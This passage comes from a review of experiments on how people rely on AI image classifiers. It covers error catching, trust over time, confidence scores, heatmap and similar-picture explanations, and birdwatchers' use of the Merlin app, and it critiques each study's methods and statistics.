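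The averages also don't show how much participants differed. In the groups that saw only false boxes, most people rejected nearly all of them, but a minority accepted nearly all. That minority was five of about 30 people with the 70 per cent system and 11 of about 30 with the 90 per cent system. The average fell mainly because more people stopped checking, rather than because everyone checked a little less.

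Participants' beliefs about the system's accuracy were related to how well they checked it. At the end of experiment 2, they estimated how often its outputs had been correct; 68 estimated correctly, 42 guessed too high and 98 too low. When the system was right half the time, participants who overestimated its accuracy gave the right answer on 67 per cent of the pictures it got wrong, compared with 85 per cent for those who estimated correctly. It is unclear which causes which, because people who think a system is accurate may check it less, and people who check less will notice fewer errors and think it more accurate.

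### Making errors more noticeable

The mix of errors also affected how many of them participants caught. When the system was right 90 per cent of the time and two-thirds of its errors were false boxes, participants caught 89 per cent of the false boxes and 44 per cent of the unmarked Ts. When only a third were false boxes, they caught 50 per cent of the false boxes and 26 per cent of the unmarked Ts. Only the difference for false boxes was statistically significant. One explanation is that errors that are easy to spot remind people that the system can be wrong, so they look harder at everything.

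Some instructions helped people find Ts that the system had missed, and others did not. In experiment 4, Matzen and colleagues told some participants that correctly classifying the pictures without a T was the most important part of the task. These participants found 51 per cent of the Ts that the 70 per cent system had left unmarked, compared with 28 per cent for those asked to do well on all the pictures. They seem to have taken this as a reason to search every unmarked picture. In experiment 5, a direct warning that the system might leave Ts unmarked did not help people find them, but a general warning to look out for errors worked better than a general request to do well. An instruction may work best if it gives people something to do, such as searching every unmarked picture.

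In *Cognitive Impacts of Computer Vision-Based Decision Support*, Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues conclude that developers should set detectors to show more doubtful boxes, because people can dismiss a false box more easily than find an object the detector missed. This argument depends on how much time users have. Matzen and colleagues cite earlier work in which people tracking a moving target while monitoring a second task did worse with an aid prone to false alarms than with one prone to misses, because they had to stop and check every alarm. Extra boxes could therefore help the road analyst if she has ten photographs to check but hinder her if she has ten thousand.

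### Experts and novices looking for cooling towers

The search puzzle requires no special knowledge, but many recognition tasks do. Gastelum and colleagues work on tools for nuclear inspectors, so they repeated the experiment with photographs of real structures. Participants judged whether each photograph showed a hyperboloid cooling tower, the wide, curved kind found at many power stations. The other photographs showed windmills, chimneys and plumes of steam whose source was out of view. The researchers again made up the outputs, which were correct 80 per cent of the time, and also tested people who saw no outputs.

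Correct boxes around cooling towers helped novices from Mechanical Turk more than they helped nuclear experts from Sandia. Wrong outputs made the novices less accurate than they were without the system, while the experts did about as well as they did without it. Both groups struggled to spot towers the system had missed. False boxes were easy for the experts to recognize but harder for the novices, who were often unsure what a cooling tower looked like and deferred to the system.

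A novice who does not know what a cooling tower looks like has little basis for rejecting a box that wrongly marks a chimney as one, even if she is sceptical of the system. Gastelum and colleagues suggest that developers may need to build different systems for experts and novices.

The comparison was a small case study. With so few experts, a moderate harm from wrong outputs could have gone unnoticed, so the result does not refute the earlier finding that automation bias affects experts too. The groups may also have differed in motivation, because the experts worked at the laboratory that ran the experiment, while the novices were doing a short paid job online.

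### Errors inside and outside what the system knows

A classifier trained on cats and dogs can mistake a cat for a dog, or it can call a squirrel a cat because it has no label for squirrels. Harris, Capiola and colleagues compared these errors in *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria* (2025). They expected people to think better of a system that failed only on animals it wasn't trained on, and to correct its errors faster and more accurately.

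In one experiment, 130 participants checked five screens of 15 labelled photographs, with 18 seconds for each screen. They could change any label to "cat", "dog" or "other". Five labels on every screen were wrong, and the system marked them with a yellow border to show low confidence. The errors were all on cats and dogs for half of the participants, and all on other small mammals for the rest.

| Measure | Errors on cats and dogs | Errors on other animals |
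|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected, out of 5 | 4.57 | 4.25 |
| Time to correct an error | 9.6 seconds | 9.1 seconds |
| Understanding of how the system works (1 to 5) | 2.85 | 3.18 |
| Willingness to rely on it (1 to 7) | 3.51 | 3.60 |

People who saw errors on other animals felt that they understood the system better. In their comments, they attributed the errors to the system having learned only cats and dogs, while people in the other group had to guess whether the lighting, the breed or the camera angle was to blame. But the first group corrected slightly fewer errors, 85 per cent compared with 91. Harris and colleagues suggest that this group may have become complacent, but acknowledge that such a small difference could be spurious. The groups did not differ significantly in their willingness to rely on the system or in how well they thought it performed.

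The yellow borders make it hard to tell whether people recognised the errors themselves. Some participants noticed that only yellow labels were wrong, so they could concentrate on those five photographs. Any corrections they missed may then be due to the 18-second limit as much as to misplaced reliance. The two groups also saw different photographs, and the squirrels could have been easier or harder to classify than the unclear cats.

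Scene context also matters, because a detector can fail on a familiar object in an unfamiliar setting. For example, it may have been trained to recognise boats from images that rarely showed them in car parks. An analyst who has learned only that the system fails on unfamiliar objects would have no reason to expect an error when a boat appears in one.

### When the error comes and how serious it is

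People may judge a system by its worst or most recent mistake instead of its overall record. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* by showing 364 people a classifier's labels for 14 images. Participants imagined they were either military operators looking for security risks or moderators protecting children on social media.

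Most groups saw one error, in which the classifier marked something harmless as dangerous. Other groups saw no error. The error came first, last or at a random point, and was either serious or minor. The researchers had asked 117 other people to rate how serious the candidate errors were. At the end, everyone rated their trust in the classifier from 1 to 5.

Trust averaged 3.03 in the serious-error groups and 3.27 in the minor-error groups. It was lowest, at 2.72, when a serious error came last, compared with 3.35 when a minor error came last. One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." In the military role, trust was 0.85 points lower when a serious error came last than when there was no error.

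Freel and colleagues conclude that late, serious errors are particularly damaging to trust, especially when the stakes are high. The evidence for this combined effect is weaker than for severity or timing alone. The main analysis classed even the groups that saw no errors as "serious" or "minor". Without these groups, severity and timing still had significant effects, but their combination did not (p = 0.08). The evidence that the military role matters is also indirect. A serious final error lowered trust significantly in that role but not in the social media role, which does not show that the size of the drop differed between the roles. With 16 groups of about 23 people, the experiment was too small to settle these questions.

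The experiment measured trust, not reliance, so we do not know whether the participants whose trust fell would have caught more errors afterwards. Those who saw an error at the end also had no time to see the classifier recover. Researchers who ask for trust ratings at the end of a session should vary the order of the images, because the ratings may otherwise reflect the last few outputs more than the whole set.

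### When the advice gets worse

In the experiments so far, the system's accuracy stayed the same for each participant. In practice, accuracy may drop when fog arrives or someone moves a camera. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) reproduced such a change at Paderborn University in Germany and also tested whether telling people to be sceptical helps.

The 131 participants attended two sessions, one to nine days apart. In the first, they classified 216 images without help. Some sorted geometric shapes into two types by rules they had to work out from examples, and others judged whether pictures of faces and objects were real or computer-generated. In the second session, they classified the same images with made-up advice on the screen. The advice was right about 90 per cent of the time for three blocks of images, then 75, 60 and 45 per cent, then 90 per cent again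 for the last three blocks.

Like a sequential test, this arrangement recorded what people would answer alone, but it did not make them commit to an answer just before they saw the advice. However, people do not always give the same answer twice, so some answers would have changed without any advice. Practice may also have improved their answers in the second session, and no group repeated the task without advice.

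Half of the participants read that the system was very good, that it could make some errors, and that they should use its advice. The others also read that its errors could be obvious to humans and that their intuition was a useful guide. They were told to remain cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the system.

The sceptical instruction did not help. Peters and Scharlau used d′, a measure from signal detection theory, to assess how well people told the two types of image apart. Between sessions, d′ rose by 0.85 in the sceptical group and 0.89 in the other. The ranges of plausible values for the two groups overlap, so the safer conclusion is that the instruction made little or no difference overall, although the article's abstract describes the sceptical group's performance as worse. A closer analysis found that sceptical participants gained slightly less from correct advice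 (0.13 less in d′) and had no clear protection from wrong advice, so if the instruction had any effect, it was to add a little under-reliance.

The instruction also had no consistent effect across settings. The researchers ran each task once in a laboratory and once online. The sceptical group did better only with the geometric shapes in the laboratory, and did worse with the same shapes online. Peters and Scharlau compare their instruction to chatbot notices that warn of possible mistakes. They cite another experiment in which a warning reduced over-reliance, perhaps because it stayed on the screen throughout.

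Participants in every instruction group could tell good advice from bad to some extent. When the advice differed from their first-session answer, they adopted it 74 per cent of the time if it was right and 35 per cent of the time if it was wrong. These figures come from the results for each instruction group, because a summary table in the article appears to have two columns swapped. RAIR was therefore 0.74 and RSR 0.65, which gives a d′ of about 1.05 for telling right advice from wrong. This is well above the invented road analyst's 0.42, but it may be inflated by answers that participants would have changed even without the advice.

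### Trust and behaviour moving apart

In the same experiment, participants' performance recovered after the advice improved, but their trust did not. Their d′ for classifying the images fell from about 2.0 to between 1.3 and 1.4 when the advice got worse, then returned to 2.0 once it improved. The trust they reported also fell, and was still lower in the final blocks than at the start. (The abstract gives the opposite direction for the change in trust, but the results section reports a fall.)

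Trust ratings were also slow to fall. They hardly changed after the first bad block, when the advice was still right about 75 per cent of the time, and fell only after the next two, so a researcher relying on them to detect the problem would have noticed it late.

People who trusted the advice more accepted more of it, with a correlation of 0.37. They gained more when the advice was right and lost more when it was wrong. High trust therefore did not indicate that they could tell which advice to accept.

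Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, found that participants' behaviour changed but their trust did not. Participants judged whether a pattern of coloured squares contained more blue or more orange, when the true ratio was 51 to 49. They answered, saw an automated system's recommendation and could then change their answer. Over 300 patterns, the system's accuracy rose from 50 to 100 per cent for one group and fell from 100 to 50 per cent for the other. Participants rated their trust every ten patterns.

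Average trust stayed about the same both in the group whose system improved and in the group whose system got worse. But when people disagreed with the recommendation, they became more likely to switch to it as the system improved, and less likely as it got worse. These two trends differed significantly from each other, although neither was significant by itself. The accuracy of people's final answers followed the system's accuracy much more clearly.

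People could have produced this pattern without sensing the change at all, so it doesn't show that they sensed it but couldn't report it. Holland and colleagues measured reliance only by the switch fraction. As a system improves, the person is wrong in a larger share of the disagreements. People with even a slight sense of their own mistakes will then switch more often, even if they treat the system the same way as before.

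Suppose someone is right 70 per cent of the time alone, and switches to the system's answer in half of the disagreements in which the system is right and 35 per cent of those in which it is wrong. If the system is right half the time and its errors are unrelated to hers, it is right in only 30 per cent of their disagreements, and she switches in about 40 per cent of them. If the system is always right, she switches in 50 per cent, a rise of 10 points with no change in her habits. Holland and colleagues found a trend of about two points per block in the improving group, or about 10 points over the six blocks. With RAIR and RSR for each block, they could have seen whether people's habits had changed.

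There are further reasons for caution. The researchers excluded 59 of their 139 recruits, mainly because their first answers were close to guesswork. The task also involved judging colours, not recognising objects, and participants never learned the right answers, so they had little to base their trust on. Holland and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with similar changes in accuracy, in which trust fell whether the system got worse or better, while participants' performance again rose and fell with the system's accuracy.

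Trust can change even when the system and its accuracy do not. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) showed people a simulated object detector whose accuracy stayed constant. Some participants only indicated whether a detection was right, while others adjusted the boxes the detector had drawn. Those who adjusted boxes thought the detector was less accurate and trusted it less. It made no significant difference whether people believed the system was learning from their corrections.

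All the groups also thought the detector was becoming less accurate, although it was not. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a system that sorted texts by topic, adjusting its list of relevant words had no such effect on trust, and people thought the system was improving. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest the results differed because a misplaced box is plainly an error, while choosing relevant words is partly a matter of opinion. The tasks also differ in other ways, including that one uses pictures and the other uses text.

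The way participants respond to a system's output can affect how they rate the system. An analyst who has to redraw every loose box around a vehicle may come to think poorly of a detector that finds vehicles well. She would then report less trust than a colleague who only accepts or rejects labels, and a researcher comparing their ratings could mistake the effect of the task for a difference between systems.

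### What simulated errors control and what they leave out

A real classifier tends to err on pictures that are blurred, crowded or unusual, so a researcher who compares people's responses to its right and wrong labels is also comparing different kinds of picture, as happened with AlexNet's errors on the unclear photographs. Matzen and colleagues say they simulated outputs for this reason. They also built matched sets of pictures, with Ts and wrong shapes of the same shade in the same places, so that the Ts would be equally hard to see in every condition.

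Simulation also lets a researcher choose when errors happen. A simulated classifier can fail only on the last image, as in Freel's experiment, or get steadily worse and then recover on schedule, which no real classifier could be relied on to do. Because the outputs do not come from a particular model, the results do not go out of date when a better one appears, although people's expectations of such systems may still change.

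The drawback of arbitrary errors is that nothing in the picture explains them. In Sandia's puzzle, the background was always cloudy and the errors could occur anywhere. Participants could catch an error by checking the shapes themselves, but they could not learn to recognise the pictures on which the system was likely to fail. An analyst uses this kind of knowledge when she learns that her detector is unreliable in fog or misses boats away from water. Experiments with arbitrary errors therefore measure how carefully people check, but reveal little about how well they learn a system's weaknesses.

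Leaving out this link could make errors either harder or easier to catch than they are in practice. Real errors may be easier to catch if their cause is visible. For example, an analyst who knows that strange scenes confuse the detector could take extra care when she sees a car in a kitchen. But real errors may be harder to catch if the same scene misleads her too, as the results from the simulated home suggest. Made-up errors are as likely to occur on easy pictures as on hard ones, whereas many real errors occur on pictures that a person would also get wrong.

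Simulation may also understate how much error catching drops when a system improves. In the Sandia experiments, the 95 per cent system's few errors were of the same kind and difficulty as the 50 per cent system's many errors, so any drop in error catching came from the participants' behaviour. Developers improving a real detector may remove the obvious errors first. The analyst would then see fewer errors and so be reminded less often to check, and the remaining errors would be harder to see.

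## Experiments that add confidence scores and explanations

If the errors left in an improved detector are hard to see, its designers can try to point them out. Many systems show a confidence score with each label, and some also show an explanation, such as a heatmap or a row of similar pictures. This information could help the analyst tell right labels from wrong ones (a higher d′), or it could only make her more or less willing to accept labels, whether right or wrong (a change in c).

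Ingram and colleagues' confidence displays had no measurable effect on acceptance, but they all showed scores from the same weak classifier. Other researchers have varied the classifier, the quality of the score and the kind of explanation, and their results have been less uniform.

### Calibrated scores can still be uninformative

A system's confidence scores are calibrated if the share of correct labels at each score equals that score. Suppose three detectors each label the analyst's 200 photographs and each gets 160 right.

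| Detector | Score | Photographs with this score | Right labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 100 | 95 |
| A | 0.65 | 100 | 65 |
| B | 0.95 | 100 | 80 |
| B | 0.65 | 100 | 80 |
| C | 0.80 | 200 | 160 |

Detector A is calibrated, but detector B's scores are 15 points too high on half of the photographs and 15 points too low on the rest. A common summary, the expected calibration error, is the average size of these gaps, weighted by the number of photographs. It is 0 for A and 0.15 for B.

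If the analyst has time to check only 100 photographs, she should choose those with the lowest scores. These contain 35 of the 40 errors with A but only 20 with B, which is what she would expect from 100 photographs picked at random. C is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help her choose which photographs to check. If B's designers corrected its scores to match how often it was right, every score would become 0.80, and B would be no more useful to her than C. A researcher therefore needs to report both how well calibrated the scores are and how well they separate right labels from wrong ones.

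Most classifiers use the probability they assign to the chosen label as its score. Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) point out in *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* that these probabilities need not match the classifier's accuracy, so wrong labels often get high scores. Scores calibrated on ordinary photographs may also be far too high on misleading ones. If a road in the photograph raises the score for "vehicle", a boulder on a road may score as highly as a van. The designers would notice this only if they checked the scores for misleading photographs separately.

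### Confidence displays with better and worse classifiers

Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2023), in *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, reused the noisy photographs and the three grades of VGG-19 from their earlier experiment. This time they ran a sequential test with 135 participants, who again learned the correct answer after each photograph. About half saw the earlier grid, in which darker green meant higher confidence. The others saw only the classifier's top choice, always in the same green.

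The table shows how the confidence display changed the odds of a correct final answer and the odds of switching. The researchers adjusted both for noise level.

| Classifier | Odds of a right final answer | Odds of switching |
|---|---|---|
| Less accurate than people | 23% lower | 56% higher |
| About as accurate as people | No significant change | 41% higher |
| More accurate than people | 14% higher | 30% lower |

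The changes in accuracy are smaller than the changes in odds. For someone who would otherwise be right 80 per cent of the time, the display would lower accuracy to about 75 per cent with the weakest classifier and raise it to about 82 per cent with the best.

Tejeda Lemus and colleagues interpret the result for the best classifier as a fall in over-reliance. But they counted all switches together, so we cannot calculate RAIR or RSR. Since people switched less and were right more often, the switches they stopped making were probably mostly harmful or useless. With the weakest classifier, the extra switches seem to have done more harm than good. This is uncertain because a different group of only 20 to 24 people used each display, and the groups' first answers may also have differed.

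The researchers suspect that calibration explains the pattern. They had not adapted the weakest classifier to noisy pictures, and its scores had the largest calibration error, so its darker greens may have misled people. However, the classifiers also differed in accuracy, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of accuracy and calibration. The confidence display also showed the classifier's alternative labels, which could have prompted people to switch for reasons unrelated to confidence.

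Confidence scores also helped in an experiment with another classifier that was more accurate than its users. Vasudevanallur Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues (2023), in *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge*, asked 201 people to choose one of six labels for each of 32 photographs of plants and animals. They used published outputs from AlexNet, which ranked the correct label first for 59 per cent of these photographs. Participants were right 36 per cent of the time before they saw AlexNet's ranking of the labels. Afterwards, those who saw only the ranking were right 52 per cent of the time, and those who also saw a probability and a coloured bar for each label were right 57 per cent.

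Participants would have scored 59 per cent by always choosing the first label. The probabilities may therefore have helped only by making people choose AlexNet's first label more often, without helping them recognise its errors. The group that saw probabilities was also less overconfident, because it was more accurate while average confidence was almost the same in both groups (56 and 58 per cent).

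### Training a system to recognise its own errors

Warmsley and colleagues tried to improve the confidence score by training a second network to estimate whether the classifier's label was right, using features the classifier had extracted from the picture. The training target was 1 for a right label and 0 for a wrong one. On a sample of test photographs, the second network gave mostly high scores to right labels and low scores to wrong ones, while the classifier's ordinary probabilities for the two overlapped heavily.

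The researchers then tested both kinds of score with 16 engineers and scientists from their own company, HRL Laboratories in California, in two rounds of eight. Each person worked through 50 photographs with each version. The classifier was right on 80 per cent of the photographs both times.

Participants decided whether to rely on the system's label before seeing it. They saw the photograph and a message indicating whether the system needed assistance, and had five seconds to decide whether to take over. If they took over, they typed a label; otherwise, the system's label stood. They then saw the system's label and its score. In the first round, the system displayed a request for help when its score was below a threshold. The threshold started at 50 per cent, fell by five points whenever someone ignored a request, and rose by five whenever someone took over without one.

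The table shows the averages for the first round. The system's accuracy implies about 10 wrong labels and 40 right ones in each session.

| | Ordinary probabilities | Learned self-assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels that people let stand, of about 10 | 4.75 | 2.37 |
| Right labels that people replaced, of about 40 | 9.37 | 4.1 |
| Joint accuracy | 90% | 95% |

Both over-reliance and under-reliance fell by about half. By a rough calculation from these averages, d′ rose from about 0.8 to 2.0, while c hardly changed (−0.33 and −0.28). So the better score helped people decide when to rely on the system, but hardly changed how willing they were to rely on it overall. Over-reliance and under-reliance also fell, and joint performance improved, in the second round, in which a trained model used both predicted trust and the score to decide when to ask for help.

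However, much of this improvement may have come from the messages. A participant who always followed them would have done better with the learned self-assessment without judging anything. The photographs were clear pictures of single objects from ten categories, so people could usually name the object when they took over. Replacing a correct label therefore took effort but reduced accuracy little. The experiment did not test people working alone, so we do not know whether the joint accuracy of 95 per cent shows complementarity.

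Participants reported about 34 per cent more trust in the version with learned self-assessment in the first round and 52 per cent more in the second. Warmsley and colleagues suggest that Ingram and colleagues found no such increase because they displayed ordinary probabilities. Another possible reason is that HRL's participants saw a running team score, which dropped when they relied on the system too much or too little. They may have trusted the better version partly because they saw a higher score when using it.

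All 16 participants had worked with AI before. Warmsley and colleagues acknowledge that no known method guarantees accurate self-assessment in new situations. Misleading scenes are likely to be difficult, because a network trained on ordinary photographs may have seen few boulders labelled "vehicle", and it assesses the same features that led the classifier to the wrong label.

### Heatmaps and similar pictures

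A score can show the analyst that a label is doubtful, but she still has to find out whether it is wrong. Explanations are supposed to give her something to check. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) compared two common kinds of explanation, heatmaps and examples of similar pictures, using ResNet-34, a classifier from 2015.

After filtering out inattentive participants, they had 161 people judging photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 categories, and 159 judging photographs of 120 breeds of dog. Each person first saw a definition and three sample pictures of the predicted category. The person then saw the photograph with the classifier's label and confidence score, and answered yes or no to whether the label was right. One group received no further help. Each of the others received one of these displays:

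- GradCAM, a heatmap that traces the label's score back to areas of the picture through the classifier's last feature layer.
- Extremal Perturbation (EP), a heatmap that shows which small part of the picture gives the label the highest score.
- A heatmap from a salient-object detector, a separate program that marks the most prominent object without using the classifier at all.
- Nearest neighbours, the three training pictures from the predicted category whose features are most similar to those of the photograph.

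Two-thirds of the labels were wrong. Half of these errors came from ordinary photographs and half from adversarial images, whose pixels the researchers had changed slightly to fool the classifier. Across all the ImageNet pictures, people shown nearest neighbours were right 76.1 per cent of the time, compared with 72.4 per cent for those shown only the score. For dogs, people shown only the score did best, with 61.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 57.2 per cent for those shown nearest neighbours and 56.7 per cent for those shown EP.

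The appendix to *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* splits the average results for the ordinary photographs by whether the classifier was right. The last two columns of the table are calculated from these averages.

| Pictures and display | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, score only | 85.6% | 60.8% | 1.34 | −0.39 |
| ImageNet, GradCAM | 89.1% | 59.4% | 1.47 | −0.50 |
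| ImageNet, EP | 86.7% | 60.3% | 1.37 | −0.42 |
| ImageNet, nearest neighbours | 89.3% | 63.3% | 1.58 | −0.45 |
| Dogs, score only | 75.1% | 41.7% | 0.47 | −0.44 |
| Dogs, GradCAM | 77.9% | 39.5% | 0.50 | −0.52 |
| Dogs, EP | 79.0% | 32.5% | 0.35 | −0.63 |
| Dogs, nearest neighbours | 79.6% | 33.0% | 0.39 | −0.63 |

On ImageNet, showing people nearest neighbours helped them accept more right labels and reject more wrong ones. On dog images, it mainly made them more willing to accept labels. Their acceptance rate rose by 4 points for right labels and 9 points for wrong ones, and they became slightly worse at telling the two apart.

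Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference to how similar the categories are. When ResNet-34 labelled a bee-eater "lorikeet", the nearest-neighbour images showed birds with a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked, so people could see the mistake. When it labelled one breed of dog as another, the images often showed dogs that looked almost identical to the one in the photograph. A person who did not know the breeds would take these images as confirmation of the label.

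The same display can still look useful if most labels are right. Nguyen and colleagues weighted their results for ordinary photographs to estimate people's accuracy on the original collection of dog pictures. The estimate was 82.9 per cent with nearest neighbours and 76.5 per cent with the score alone. But the classifier was right on 82.5 per cent of the pictures in this mix, so a person who accepted every label would have done almost as well as the group with neighbours. The display raised accuracy largely by making people accept more labels.

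The salient-object heatmap is a useful control because it contains no information about the classifier's decision. On ImageNet, people who used it did about as well as those who used GradCAM or EP, with no statistically significant differences between the three groups. On ordinary dog photographs, they rejected 46 per cent of the wrong labels, more than any other group, but they also accepted the fewest right ones. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that people distrusted the classifier because these heatmaps looked vague or irrelevant, rather than because they had spotted its errors.

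Without such a control, a researcher may credit an explanation's content with an effect that any similar display would have had. *Believing without Seeing*, a 2025 study of explanations from vision-language models, uses a comparable control for scores. In its user study, which had 50 right and 50 wrong answers, some participants saw scores for the quality of the explanation and others saw random numbers presented as confidence. If people judged answers equally well with either, the information in the quality scores would not be helping them.

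### Explanations that do not match the label

A separate program often produces the explanation, so it can be wrong even when the label is right. Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested how this affects people identifying birds. (XAI means explainable AI.) They recruited 136 people, mostly through birdwatching and conservation groups and an online research platform, and used a short test to sort them into 83 experts and 53 non-experts.

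In this sequential test, each participant identified 12 birds and saw an explanation with each of the system's labels. One group read a sentence describing features of the bird, such as its yellow belly and grey head, and the other saw three similar pictures. The researchers chose the photographs so that every participant saw three birds for each of the four combinations of correct or incorrect label and correct or incorrect explanation.

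The researchers counted an explanation as correct if it fitted the label, even when the label itself was wrong, so a "correct" explanation can make a wrong label look well supported. An "incorrect" explanation may even help people notice the mistake. For example, the system labelled a Tennessee warbler "orange-crowned warbler", but all three similar pictures given as the explanation showed Tennessee warblers. In the results below, explanations are therefore called matching or mismatched.

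Matching pictures made experts more likely to accept both correct and incorrect labels. Their RSR fell from 0.57 with mismatched pictures to 0.29 with matching ones. Their RAIR rose by 0.16, although the evidence for this difference was weak (p = 0.10). Experts seem to have treated three pictures of the same species as a sign that the label was right, but the pictures only showed that the explanation was consistent with the label.

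Matching pictures raised non-experts' RAIR by 0.26 but made no significant difference to their RSR. Non-experts had named only 6 to 8 per cent of the birds correctly on their own, so they had very few right answers to keep, and their RSR is too imprecise to support any conclusion. Written descriptions had smaller effects, and whether they matched the label made no significant difference to RAIR or RSR in either group. This may be because a wrong detail in a sentence is harder to notice than a picture of a different bird. The tone of the explanation, from "might be" to "definitely", also made no measurable difference.

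Morrison and colleagues propose a measure called deception of reliance, which combines the changes in RAIR and RSR:

deception of reliance = √[(change in RAIR)² + (change in RSR)²]

For experts with similar pictures, the formula gives √(0.16² + 0.28²), or 0.32. This is the size of the change in reliance, not its direction. The result would also be 0.32 if both measures had improved by the same amounts, so researchers still need to report the two changes separately.

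Experts achieved complementarity. Their accuracy rose from about 48 to 57 per cent with written descriptions and from 46 to 55 per cent with pictures, compared with 50 per cent for the system alone. Non-experts reached 46 per cent with descriptions and 43 per cent with pictures, below the 50 per cent they would have got by accepting every label. But the researchers had chosen the photographs so that the system was right on half of them. It was right on 86 per cent of the larger set they chose from, which experts would have found much harder to beat.

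*Imperfections of XAI* (Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) appears to report the same experiment, since the numbers of experts and non-experts and their test scores match exactly. The two articles should therefore count as one piece of evidence. The later article adds participants' ratings of whether they preferred to think in words or pictures. Among those who preferred words, joint accuracy was 63.5 per cent with matching sentences and 51.0 per cent with mismatched ones. This result is better treated as an idea to test than as a finding, because splitting 136 people by thinking style and type of explanation leaves small groups, and the article's threshold for significance is a p-value of 0.1.

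A newer experiment lets users correct the explanation. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) tests systems that first detect named features, called concepts, and then use them to choose a label. In an unfamiliar classification task, people without help were right 74 per cent of the time. When the system was right, accuracy rose to 85 per cent with the label alone and to 89 or 90 per cent with the concepts as well. When the system was wrong, accuracy did not improve significantly.

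Participants noticed some of the system's mistakes about concepts. Those who could adjust the concepts adjusted 33 per cent of the wrongly detected ones and 5 per cent of the others. But 30 of the 86 people in this group never adjusted any. On this evidence, being able to find a mistake in an explanation did not make people significantly better at rejecting a wrong label.

### Heatmaps that highlight the object when the background mattered

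The bird experiment tested explanations that visibly conflicted with the label. A heatmap can also mislead without the user seeing it, by highlighting the object when the classifier used the background. *Lost in Context* (Adhikari, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with ResNet-50, a classifier from 2015. The GradCAM heatmap highlighted the sofa in a photograph, but the classifier's predictions included "lakeside" and "coast".

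They also measured how several heatmap methods divide their highlighting between object and background:

background share = highlighting on the background ÷ all highlighting in the picture

When they replaced the background with black pixels, the background share should have been close to zero, but it was above 30 per cent. Plain noise gave similar results. Heatmaps can therefore make a classifier appear to use a background that contains no information, as well as hide its use of an informative background.

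The heatmaps were somewhat informative. In the collection with swapped backgrounds, the background share was about 20 per cent higher for pictures that ResNet-50 got wrong than for those it got right. It was also higher for a version of the classifier that was trained on a smaller collection and lost more accuracy when the background changed. But among the pictures that the classifier got right, the share was much the same whether the background was original or from a different category. An average difference between right and wrong labels may help a developer compare models, but it may not be clear enough to help a user judge one picture.

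Adhikari and colleagues did not test human participants, so the effects on the analyst described here are inferred. If she sees a boulder labelled "vehicle" with a heatmap covering the boulder, she may conclude that the label was based on the boulder's shape, when it was based mostly on the road. She might then doubt the label less than she would have without the heatmap. If the heatmap instead highlighted the road around a real van, she might reject the correct label because it seemed to be based on the background.

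Some tests with people make this plausible. Ingram's participants felt they understood wrong labels better with a heatmap. On dog photographs, Nguyen and colleagues found that GradCAM and EP often highlighted the whole face, which they believe made wrong labels more convincing. They also compared people's accuracy with standard scores for how well a heatmap covers the object, and found correlations between −0.12 and 0.22. Developers who choose heatmaps by these scores would favour neat coverage of the object, which is a weak guide to whether people will judge the label correctly.

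On the other hand, people may pay too little attention to heatmaps for them to do much harm. Nguyen and colleagues cite an experiment by Julius Adebayo and others in which people looking for faults in a model relied mainly on its labels and made little use of the heatmaps. The salient-object result also suggests that the exact content of a heatmap often matters little.

Similar pictures could also mislead people when an object appears in a misleading scene. The classifier's features describe the whole photograph, so the pictures it finds most similar may match the scene more than the object. For a water bird called a coot, Nguyen and colleagues' display showed other coots in similar scenes around a pond. For the boulder, it might show vehicles on similar roads. An analyst who compared the objects would see that the boulder had no wheels or windows, but one who glanced at the row might notice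 only how well the roads matched.

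## Evidence from professional users and systems in use

People who use a recognition system for their own purposes can often check its output against a map, an older photograph or the object itself. An analyst who doubts the label "vehicle", for example, could ask someone to go and look at the road. A misleading background in the picture does not affect this evidence. Most experiments give participants only a picture and the system's output, and the participants have little at stake.

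### Birdwatchers who look beyond the photograph

Merlin is a free phone app that names birds from photographs and sound recordings. *Humans, AI, and Context* (Kim, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 20 regular users, of whom seven knew little about birds and seven knew a great deal. Most thought the app was right at least nine times in ten, which fits a developer's 2016 estimate of about 90 per cent for good photographs.

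On the whole, the app's users trusted it, but many checked a name before accepting it. Some asked whether the bird was common in the area or whether anyone had seen one there recently. Some were warier when the app named a small brown bird, a kind that even experts confuse. Others compared their photograph with the app's reference pictures, feature by feature, or tried to see a bird that the app had identified by its song. A few sent the result to more experienced birdwatchers. Some ignored a name they could not confirm, however good they thought the app was.

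Some of these checks add more than others. Users can tell Merlin where and when they saw the bird, so checking the name against local records may repeat something the app has already done. Seeing the bird after hearing it gives new evidence.

One participant who checked for rarity would accept the app's report of an uncommon bird but "definitely not" a super rare one. This rule is sensible, because even an accurate app will be wrong more often than right when it reports a very rare bird. But someone who follows it strictly will also reject the correct reports.

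The people who most needed the app were the least able to check its answers. Three who knew little about birds said they could not judge its accuracy, and one of them explained, "I don't know enough to know if it would be making mistakes." They could compare pictures or ask someone else, but they did not know which features to compare or which birds were unlikely.

Kim and colleagues also asked whether participants would use Merlin to identify a sick bird that a vet did not recognise. Some thought it was worth trying. Others said that if neither they nor the vet could identify the bird, the app probably couldn't either, and that sick birds are often young, which makes them harder to identify. The same reasoning applies to other recognition systems, because people tend to use them for hard cases, where accuracy may be far below the system's average.

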